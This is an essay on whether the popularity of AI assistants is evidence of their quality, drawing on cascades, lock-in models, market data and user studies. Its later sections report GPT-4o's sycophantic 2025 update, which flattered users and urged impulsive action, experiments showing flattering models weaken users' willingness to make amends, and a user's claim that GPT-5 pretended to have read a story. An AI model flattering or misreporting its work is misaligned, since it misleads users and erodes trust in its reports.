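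If people judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is wrong 21.6 per cent of the time, in a group of eleven 7.8 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about once in 77,000 decisions. If a million people had each tried two assistants and judged them independently with this accuracy, we could be practically certain that the majority had picked the better one.

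Even people who do not influence one another may not judge independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes in a secret ballot can still be correlated because voters share evidence, concepts and circumstances. For example, a misleading witness can mislead the whole jury. Similarly, a million people who try an assistant in separate rooms may all find its confident tone convincing.

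Suppose that in 80 per cent of comparisons the better assistant also makes the better impression, and each user picks it with probability 0.8. In the other 20 per cent the worse assistant makes the better impression, and each user picks the better one with probability only 0.3. On average, users are still right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70 per cent of the time. But the majority vote of a very large group is now wrong in nearly all the misleading comparisons, or about 20 per cent of the time, and adding more users would not help.

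The Encyclopedia therefore rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible, but it defends the claim that larger groups tend to do better than smaller ones. That weaker claim holds if people are competent more often than not across the situations they face.

### When people copy one another

Many people choose an assistant because others use it. Two 1992 papers showed that this can lead a crowd to the wrong choice even if everyone reasons perfectly. One was by the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and the other was *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

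Suppose people choose one after another between two assistants, A and B, each equally likely to be the better one. Each person has private evidence, such as a short trial, that points to the better assistant 70 per cent of the time. Everyone can see earlier people's choices but not their trial results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a person goes by their own trial.

The first person chooses according to their own trial. So does the second, because if their trial conflicts with the first person's choice, the evidence is balanced and they follow their own result. Suppose both choose A. The third person then knows of two trials that favoured A. If their own favours B, it cancels one of these and leaves one in favour of A, so A still has a 70 per cent chance of being better. The third person therefore chooses A whatever their own trial showed, and the fourth person learns nothing new from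 this choice. The fourth and everyone after them are in the same position as the third. Economists call this an information cascade.

The first two trials are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree and cancel out, leaving the third person in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore settles on the worse assistant with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5 per cent. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. The second person's choice is then weaker evidence of how their trial went, and the error rate rises to about 24.7 per cent.

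If everyone breaks ties by following their own trial, the leader in a cascade has an 84.5 per cent chance of being the better assistant. Its lead is much stronger evidence of quality than the preinstalled assistant's lead, but that evidence is no stronger after a million users than after the two who started the cascade.

This also makes cascades fragile. Suppose an independent laboratory publishes a test that identifies the better assistant 90 per cent of the time, and the test favours B. Before the test, the odds that A was better were 0.49 to 0.09, or about 5.4 to 1. The result divides those odds by 9, so the chance that A is better drops to about 38 per cent. New users should now choose B, even though a million people chose A.

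*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares people who see only one another's choices with people who also see one another's private evidence. In the second case, the evidence keeps accumulating, and people eventually settle on the right choice. Published trial results are therefore better evidence of quality than a count of users. The review also mentions research on patients who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the transplant queue had refused them.

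In these models, each person chooses once and nobody learns how the choice turned out. Users of AI assistants can change their minds, and a programmer whose assistant keeps writing code that fails has a reason to switch. But someone who asks questions whose answers they can't check may never find out that they followed the crowd to a worse assistant.

### The Music Lab experiment

Market history happens only once, so we can't see whether a popular assistant would have won again if the market had restarted from the same point. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this by running the same market several times. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download them for free.

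Two experiments each had about 7,000 participants. In both, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, who could also see how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads. The first experiment listed the songs in random order. In the second, the eight worlds listed them by number of downloads, which made popularity more noticeable.

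Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who could not see what others had downloaded. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds, where people could see earlier downloads, than in this independent group. A song's share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment.

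Better songs still did better on average. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible, and the ranks of middling songs were the hardest to predict. If the same is true of AI assistants, a leading position is good evidence that an assistant is not among the worst, but weak evidence that it is better than another good one.

The comparison has limits. "Quality" here means what these listeners chose when they could not see what others had chosen, so it measures taste rather than merit by an outside standard. Participants could take part only once, and half of them listened to no more than one song. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and media attention, but an assistant's users have months to discover its faults.

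In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts describe a later experiment in which they inverted the displayed popularity of songs in a similar market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered.

### Counting users or counting satisfied triers

Popularity affects which products people try, but it may have less effect on whether they like them. Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues build a model on this assumption in *Aligning Popularity and Quality in Online Cultural Markets*. They define quality as the chance that someone who tries a product then buys it. They prove that if a website lists products in order of this quality, the best product eventually takes the whole market, and that showing people how often others have bought each product helps it do so. In an experiment, Abeliuk, Berbeglia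 and colleagues also found that social influence need not make a market unpredictable.

Suppose 10 million people try one assistant and 3 million keep it, while 1 million try another and 600,000 keep it. The first has five times as many users, but it kept 30 per cent of the people who tried it, while the second kept 60 per cent. These retention rates are better evidence of what users think than the total numbers of users, provided that similar people tried both assistants. If the smaller assistant attracted mainly enthusiasts, its rate will overstate its appeal to people in general.

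The number of products people compare also matters. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues) models users who each look at a few items and pick the best of them. If users see items at random, comparing two is enough for the popularity ranking to match the quality ranking in the long run. If the items they see are mildly skewed towards popular ones, they may have to compare far more. A strong skew brings the necessary number back down, but the best item then takes almost the whole market. If enough users take the most popular item without comparing anything, the rankings may never match, however carefully everyone else chooses.

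### Does survival explain success?

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about theories. Modern physics predicts many things with great accuracy, and in 1975 Hilary Putnam argued that this would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Bas van Fraassen replied in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that selection explains this accuracy without a miracle. Scientists drop theories that make bad predictions, so the ones they still use are bound to be successful. He compared this to why mice run from cats. Species that failed to cope with their enemies died out, so we can explain the mice's behavior without supposing they understand that cats are their enemies.

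Peter Lipton objected that selection explains why the theories we have are successful, but not why any particular theory is. If a club admits only redheads, its rule explains why all the members have red hair, but not why Arthur, one of the members, does. That depends on his genes. Similarly, if users abandon inaccurate assistants, that can explain why the remaining ones are accurate. To learn why a particular assistant is accurate, we have to look at its training and design. Van Fraassen could accept this, since he was explaining the success of science as a whole. Selection and truth can also both help explain a theory's success, since it may pass its tests because it is roughly true.

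Another objection is that selection does not explain why a theory succeeds at predictions nobody had made when scientists chose it. Suppose that 1,000 AI systems answer ten yes-or-no questions by guessing. On average, about one of them will get all ten right. If we keep only that one, selection fully explains its perfect record, but we should expect it to get only half of the next ten questions right. Good theories keep succeeding on new questions, so they must have something that selection on past results does not guarantee. Van Fraassen answers that they have captured real regularities in what we observe. His critics say this leaves open how the theories did so, and many of them answer that the theories are approximately true.

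Even continued success does not prove that a theory is true. Larry Laudan pointed to theories that succeeded for a long time and turned out to be false, such as the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre, but astronomers kept using it for more than a thousand years because it predicted the positions of the planets well enough.

We can expect AI systems that survive competition to be good at whatever people tested when choosing them, at least in conditions like those of the test. If programmers keep the assistants whose code runs, those assistants will probably write code that runs, but that code may have security holes that the programmers never looked for.

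## Head starts, defaults and switching

People in an information cascade copy the crowd because they think it may know something they don't. But a product can also become more useful as more people adopt it. A popular assistant attracts companies that build add-ons for it, and its users can help one another. Economists say such a product has increasing returns, meaning that each adoption makes the next more likely. A small early lead can then grow into a large one, whether or not the leader is better.

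### Arthur's competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Customers of two types, with opposite tastes, arrive one at a time in random order, and each adopts one of two technologies for good. A customer's benefit from a technology is:

Benefit = its value to that type of customer + *r* × number of earlier adopters

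Here *r* is how much each earlier adoption adds. Suppose the technologies are two assistants, A and B. Programmers value A at 10 and B at 6, novelists value A at 6 and B at 10, and *r* is 1. While neither assistant is more than 4 adopters ahead, programmers choose A and novelists choose B. But once A is 5 ahead, its lead is worth 5 to a novelist, who loses only 4 by giving up B. Novelists then choose A too, so its lead keeps growing and B never gets another customer, a result Arthur called lock-in.

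If programmers and novelists are equally common, A's lead goes up or down by one with each customer, as if by coin toss. The two assistants are equally likely to be the first to get 5 ahead, which takes 25 customers on average. As in a cascade, the customers who come after that add no evidence about which assistant is better.

Now suppose that 60 per cent of customers are programmers, so A suits more people. From an even start, A wins the market 88 per cent of the time, and its win is good evidence that it suits more people. A's chance of winning drops to 57 per cent if B already has 3 adopters when A launches, and to 34 per cent if B has 4.

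None of this happens without increasing returns. If *r* is zero, everyone chooses by their own taste, and market shares come to match the mix of customers. If each adoption makes a technology less attractive, perhaps because crowding slows it down, the market also divides in a predictable way.

Lock-in can leave everybody worse off. In one of Arthur's examples, all customers have the same tastes. The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, but each adoption of A adds 0.1 to its value, while each adoption of B would add 0.3. Everyone chooses A, because nobody gains by going first with B. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 with the same number.

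The basic model assumes that customers never change their minds, that the benefits of popularity grow without limit, and that no company owns either technology. If the benefits level off, both technologies can survive. If a company owns one of the technologies, it can also give it away until it catches up.

### Two equal products in an urn

A simpler process, named after the mathematician George Pólya, produces a leader by chance alone. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, which stand for the first customers of two identical products. We draw a ball at random, put it back and add another of the same colour, then repeat. Each added ball stands for a new customer, who is therefore more likely to choose the product that already has more customers.

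After the first draw, one colour has two of the three balls, so the second draw matches the first with probability 2/3. After two draws, the urn therefore holds three red balls and one blue with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the reverse with probability 1/3, and two of each with probability 1/3. At every later stage, all the possible numbers of red balls are also equally likely. The share of red eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Half the time, one of the two identical products ends up with at least three quarters of the market.

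Early draws matter most, because one extra ball changes the proportions more when the urn holds three balls than when it holds three thousand. If each product starts with ten balls, one of them ends up with at least three quarters of the market only about 2 per cent of the time. If red starts with three and blue with one, blue finishes ahead only one time in eight. Shares in the urn always settle, so a market share that has held steady for years isn't evidence that the leader deserves its lead.

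### The keyboard dispute

Economists disagree about whether real markets have locked in an inferior product, and have argued most about the keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traced the QWERTY layout to the 1870s, when Christopher Sholes was trying to stop the moving parts of an early typewriter from jamming. Later machines did not have this problem. But typists had learned QWERTY, so offices bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

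Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. The Navy's report did not compare the layouts fairly, and Dvorak was serving in the Navy as an efficiency expert. In a 1956 test for the US government, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to match their old speed on Dvorak's layout. When they and a group of QWERTY typists then trained further, the QWERTY typists improved more. Other studies found that Dvorak's layout had a small advantage or none. QWERTY had also beaten many rival keyboards in the 1880s and 1890s, some of them in public typing contests.

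In a later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis argued that a market has failed only if people could have avoided the worse outcome at an acceptable cost, given what they knew at the time. They thought nobody had shown a convincing case of such a failure. David answered that his main point was that early events can decide which product wins, even if the winner is no worse than its rivals.

Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right about typing speeds. But if the layouts are nearly equal and retraining takes weeks, QWERTY would have survived whether it was slightly better or slightly worse. Its long success shows only that no rival was so much better that switching was worth the effort. Likewise, the easier it is to leave an AI system, the more we learn from people staying with it.

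### How much of Google's share is habit?

Changing search engines takes a few clicks, yet Google has about 90 per cent of web searches worldwide and pays $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and phones. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this share depends on quality, habit and mistaken beliefs. They recruited 2,354 desktop computer users in the United States and recorded their searches with a browser extension. Before the experiment, 96 per cent of them used Google for most searches.

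One group simply had to choose a search engine, and got help setting it up. Only 1.2 per cent of the Google users in this group chose Microsoft's Bing, so the effort of changing a setting does not explain why most people stayed with Google.

Another group could earn money by using Bing for two weeks, after which they chose freely between search engines. Fifty-eight per cent of Google users accepted an offer of $10, and a third of those who switched then kept Bing. Of those who kept it, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected. Bing users who tried Google changed their opinions much less, probably because they already knew Google well.

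A third group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to change it back. Among those who accepted, 60 per cent were still using Bing after two weeks and 46 per cent after two months. When Allcott and colleagues asked the remaining users why, 38 per cent said they preferred Bing, and 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy.

The researchers then used these results to estimate what would happen if everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both engines were. Bing's share of the two-engine market would rise from 11 to 24 per cent, leaving Google with 76 per cent. Google's lead is therefore a fair guide to which engine most people prefer, but habit and ignorance make it larger.

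A choice screen on Google's Chrome browser would add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share, since people would choose before trying Bing. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points but leave many people with an engine they strongly disliked, a loss equivalent to $73 per person per year. If people started with Bing and saw a choice screen later, Google's share would fall by 15 points and users would be about as well off as before.

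For some of the people trying Bing, the extension reversed the order of the search results on each page. These people rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's share among them was only 3.4 points lower than among other participants who received the same offer. That difference could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points. Even so, people noticed that the product was worse and mostly kept using it, which makes it harder to infer quality from use.

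The participants were better educated and richer than the average American, and the results may not apply to phones, where changing a default can be harder.

### Defaults for AI assistants

Google has used some of the same methods to distribute Gemini, its AI assistant. Peter Fitzgerald, a Google vice-president, testified in April 2025 that the company had been paying Samsung since January to install Gemini on its phones. That September, Judge Amit Mehta, ruling on how to restore competition in search, barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Gemini.

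It is hard to say how much these arrangements have helped. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a summary of data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, attributes Gemini's growth partly to its place in Android, Google's phone software. But Google also released a stronger model, Gemini 3, in November 2025, and Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* reports that Gemini's share of weekly app downloads rose afterwards. Visits to Gemini's website doubled between August and November, while visits to ChatGPT's rose by about 1 per cent. A default on Android phones does not easily explain a rise in website visits. Comparing Gemini's growth on Android phones and iPhones would help to separate the two explanations, if the owners of each were otherwise similar.

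Claude has grown without a similar advantage, since its developer, Anthropic, makes neither phones nor an operating system. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that the share of new users still using its website after six months rose from 25 to 45 per cent. As with the two assistants compared earlier, retention is more informative than the number of visits, though the later users may just have needed Claude more. The low share of paid traffic doesn't rule out an effect from advertising, because people can see an advertisement and type in the address later. Anthropic's advertising spending in the United States in early 2026 was almost thirteen times the amount a year earlier, according to Huang.

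People also change assistants for reasons unrelated to how well they work. After OpenAI reached an agreement with the US Department of War in 2026, about three times as many Americans as usual uninstalled ChatGPT. Many appeared to move to Claude because its developer, Anthropic, had declined to work with the department. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT for five days in March. Some of these users may have considered the companies' conduct part of what makes a product good, but their choice is weak evidence of how accurate either assistant is.

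### When the chosen system gets the data

An AI system can also benefit from a head start by learning from its users. In *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and Kwon, 2021), several programs compete to make predictions, such as whether a person earns a high income. All use the same learning method and begin with a small random sample of data. Users then arrive one at a time. Each program makes a prediction, the user picks one program, and only that program receives the correct answer and adds the case to its training data.

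Users may have some idea which prediction is right, and the number α measures how good their information is. At α = 0, they choose at random. At α = 2, a user is about 7 times as likely to pick a given program that is right as a given one that is wrong. At α = 8, the user is almost 3,000 times as likely.

The researchers ran the competition on income records, hand gestures and pictures of clothing. When users were well informed, the programs specialized. A program that by chance started out slightly better at recognizing a fist attracted more users who were making fists, and so got more data on fists. With four neural networks and five gestures, three networks became good at one or two gestures and poor at the rest, and the fourth was split between two. When the programs competed to predict incomes, one specialized in men and another in women.

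This differs from Arthur's lock-in because the market divides among several winners, each with its own group of customers. But it creates a similar problem for anyone judging by success. A specialized program is more accurate for the people who choose it than for the whole population. Ginart and colleagues also found that competition made programs less accurate on the whole population than programs trained on the same number of randomly chosen cases. A new customer from a different group should therefore expect worse results than existing customers get.

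More competition helped users only up to a point. Users had no choice when there was one program, but when there were several, well-informed users could find one that suited them. When there were too many, each program had too little data to be good at anything. For one learning method and the gesture data, users got the most accurate predictions with 16 programs.

The best number depends on the assumption that there is a fixed amount of data to share out. Real developers can buy data or collect it from the web, and an open model run on people's own computers usually sends no data back to its developer. Data from users may also add little once a company has plenty. Allcott and colleagues estimated that if Bing had Google's data on searches and clicks, its click-through rate on new queries would rise only from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. They regard this estimate as more speculative than their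 experiment.

### Do people who use AI switch?

If AI markets lock in, early leaders should keep their lead. The best evidence against lock-in comes from businesses that pay to use models in their own software. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied two services that sell this access, Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter. OpenRouter offers hundreds of models through a single connection, so a programmer can often switch models by changing a name in the code. Use is measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

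In December 2025 the ten most popular models on OpenRouter handled about 60 per cent of all tokens. Three months earlier those models had handled about 30 per cent, and in February none of them had been released. The leading company also changed. Anthropic peaked at half of all use early in the year, Google later rose above 40 per cent, and xAI, the developer of Grok, gained rapidly after August.

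When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly all of the model's early customers came from Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4o lost very little. This looks like fierce competition if we count each model separately, but more like an upgrade if we count by company. Some customers also kept using old models after better-rated ones appeared. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* suggests possible reasons: testing a new model is expensive, customers may have built their software around the old one, or the old one may suit them better in ways that tests miss.

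The share of firms on Azure using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 per cent in mid-2025. Most of these firms still sent more than 90 per cent of their tokens to one model. Demirer and colleagues think the firms were mainly trying out the other models.

ChatGPT, the early leader among the general public, has lost much of its share of users but apparently much less of its share of total use. *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) gives figures from the app-tracking firm Apptopia. The American Bazaar reports Sensor Tower's count of people who use each assistant by app or website, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives estimates of how often people use six chatbots.

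| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| App market share | January 2025 | 69.1% | 14.7% |
| App market share | Early 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% |
| Share of people using assistants by app or website | End of May 2026 | 46% | 27.7% |
| Share of sessions across six chatbots | September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% |

The measures differ too much for us to read the last row as a recovery. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a week counts as one user of each, but accounts for seventy ChatGPT sessions a week and one Gemini session. Nolan reports that one in five users has several AI apps. ChatGPT was also still growing. It reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, two months after its share of people first fell below half, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). The market was growing faster. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI search is fragmenting,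 ageing and filling with ads* that visits to AI websites rose 70 per cent in a year.

So ChatGPT's head start did not shut out its rivals the way a head start does in Arthur's model, where customers choose only once. Many people have tried another assistant, or started with one, but most use still goes to ChatGPT. They may have tried the others and liked ChatGPT better, or they may open it out of habit. An experiment like the one on search engines could show how much preference and habit each matter, by paying people to use another assistant for two weeks and then letting them choose freely.

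### Towards better models or cheaper ones?

Demirer and colleagues also compared use on OpenRouter with independent test scores, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills. In January 2025, half of all tokens went to models scoring 0.30 or less. By the end of the year, this midpoint had risen to 0.44. The average price per token stayed roughly the same while the price of any given level of ability fell steeply, so buyers used the savings to get better models.

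Usage shifted towards models with higher scores, but much of the shift happened because better models became available. Customers who moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, got a better model without leaving Anthropic. The shift therefore doesn't show that customers were leaving worse companies for better ones.

Between companies, the pattern was mixed. Anthropic reached its peak with models that were among the best available at programming. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also succeeded, and it was fast and cheap but well short of the best. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, also fast and cheap, replaced Anthropic's models as programmers' favourite. xAI had arranged for several coding tools to offer it free for a limited time, so price and distribution both helped. At the end of the year, the best model scored above 0.7, but about 90 per cent of tokens went to models scoring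 0.6 or less.

Choosing a lower-scoring model can be sensible. The models people used for programming scored 0.51 on average, and those for translation 0.32. If a cheap model translates well enough, a customer gains nothing by paying for one that can also solve hard mathematics problems. But people do not always pay more when the stakes are higher. Customers paid about $1.40 per million tokens of input for help improving websites' search rankings, and only $0.16 for legal work.

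Price affects use even when quality is the same. Several companies often run identical copies of an open model, which anybody can download, and charge different prices. When one of them cut its price by 1 per cent, use of its copy rose by about 1.1 per cent. Some of this increase happened without customers deciding to switch, because OpenRouter's software can automatically send requests to cheaper providers.

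However, price does not explain why open models have so few users. They cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with the same test scores, but their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to only 45 per cent in August, and fell back to 25 per cent by December. The closed models may be better in ways the tests don't measure, in which case their popularity is evidence of quality. Or customers may be paying for a familiar brand, or for better support and privacy. A company could find out which by giving its staff both kinds of model unlabelled and seeing whether they still preferred the closed one.

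## What users approve of and what benefits them

Even a blind comparison shows only which model people like better. They often rate an answer seconds after reading it, before they can tell whether it helped them.

### How a flattering update passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested the model. Each stage selected among answers or versions of the model, using its own signal of which were better.

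During training, the model writes answers, a set of rewards scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The rewards measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These data are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

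Suppose someone asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. An answer that points out the flaw gets 8 points from the main reward and 4 from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, while an answer that praises the plan gets 6 and 9. If the thumbs data make up a fifth of the total score, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. If they make up two fifths, the praise scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.4, even though the main reward has not changed.

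OpenAI then ran offline tests, which need no users, on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results were generally good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, engineers had made many versions of the model and kept the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Choosing versions by those scores could have reduced flattery only if the high-scoring versions happened to flatter less.

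OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which small groups of users try different versions. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up ratings, which the model had also been trained to earn. If flattery raised the ratings during training, it would raise them in the test too.

Experienced staff also talked with the model, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said that it felt slightly off. This was the only warning, and it was vague, because some testers worried about the model's tone and style but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks that the company's biggest mistake was to trust the tests over the staff's impressions.

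A company can't cancel every release that makes someone uneasy, but the A/B tests could not settle this particular worry. Users would have come back to either a better model or a more flattering one, so their return probably did little to show which they had been given (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

The update reached all users by 25 April. Over the weekend, OpenAI's staff saw that, as well as complimenting people, the model encouraged their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

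### Experiments with flattering advice

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reported that training on human feedback can encourage models to put agreement ahead of accuracy. Later experiments tested how such models affect their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two of these experiments, and the version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third.

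The researchers first measured how often AI models side with their users. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, the community had judged that the poster did. Eleven leading models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases on average.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either defended their behaviour or said they were in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table compares ratings after the flattering and critical versions.

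| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from AI or a person | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Of the participants who had read criticism, 75 per cent apologized or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattery. Participants still rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and, in the live chats, said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair". A warm tone did not change how participants judged the dispute. Those who thought the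 reply came from an AI trusted it less, but flattery influenced them just as much.

In the imagined disputes, the community had judged the behaviour to be wrong, so the flattering reply was probably bad advice. The live chats are more realistic but harder to interpret, because nobody could check who had been in the right. If a participant had behaved well, the critical version would have given the worse advice. There was also no neutral version, so participants may have preferred flattery partly because they disliked being criticised. The participants, all from the United States, said after a single conversation whether they would return, which may not match what they would do. OpenAI's tests of HH provide some evidence of actual behaviour, since users did come back to it more often.

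In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a thumbs-up more often than average.

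Some users sent other people personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when Claude wrote the message would not reflect that later regret. Other users may have had no regrets. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a real and lasting wish to let someone else decide, and they do not regard deference as harmful in itself.

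### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many of them protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although some business customers kept it until April. In October, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that the campaign was continuing, with supporters asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that it would survive without the company.

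OpenAI had withdrawn the April update more than three months before the protests, so the protesters were defending a different version. Their reasons also went well beyond liking praise. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used an AI model to classify 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. About 23,000 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing its removal, and a post could count towards two kinds of reason.

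| Reason | Share of posts that gave one |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 31% |
| Users' rights, such as choice and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) read 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and lost it without warning. Others had spent a long time learning its quirks and how to get good results from it. Some described it as a friend, and one said it had saved them from anxiety and depression. Many objected most to having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote.

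Some complaints were about the quality of the new model's work. A Reddit user quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) had found GPT-4o good at noticing symbolism and irony in fiction. The user said GPT-5 made things up twice in one session and pretended to have read a story it clearly had not. If GPT-4o was the better critic of fiction, this user's loyalty to it was evidence of merit. Comparing the two models on the same stories could have shown whether GPT-4o was better.

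Attachment is harder to interpret. Someone who has confided in an assistant for a year may be worse off without it, so their wish to keep it isn't a mistake. But much of what they value comes from the time they have spent with it, which no new model can offer at first, however good it is. If GPT-5 had come out first, some of the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o might have campaigned to keep GPT-5 instead. Their loyalty shows that GPT-4o had come to matter to them, but not that a newcomer should choose it over GPT-5.

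It is also hard to say how many people wanted to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) said before the retirement that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The posts in Wu's collection came from 6,270 accounts, with about ten posts each. But OpenAI's own decisions partly explain the low share of use. GPT-4o was no longer the default, and one Reddit user complained that the option was buried in the settings. From September 2025, the company also sometimes moved sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

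The campaign also affected later models. OpenAI said that feedback about GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over these traits. Users' attachment to GPT-4o therefore kept it in ChatGPT for six more months and helped carry some of its manner into its successors.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Users can also be wrong about plain matters of fact, such as how long a job takes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with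 AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. After finishing, they estimated that it had saved them 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI.

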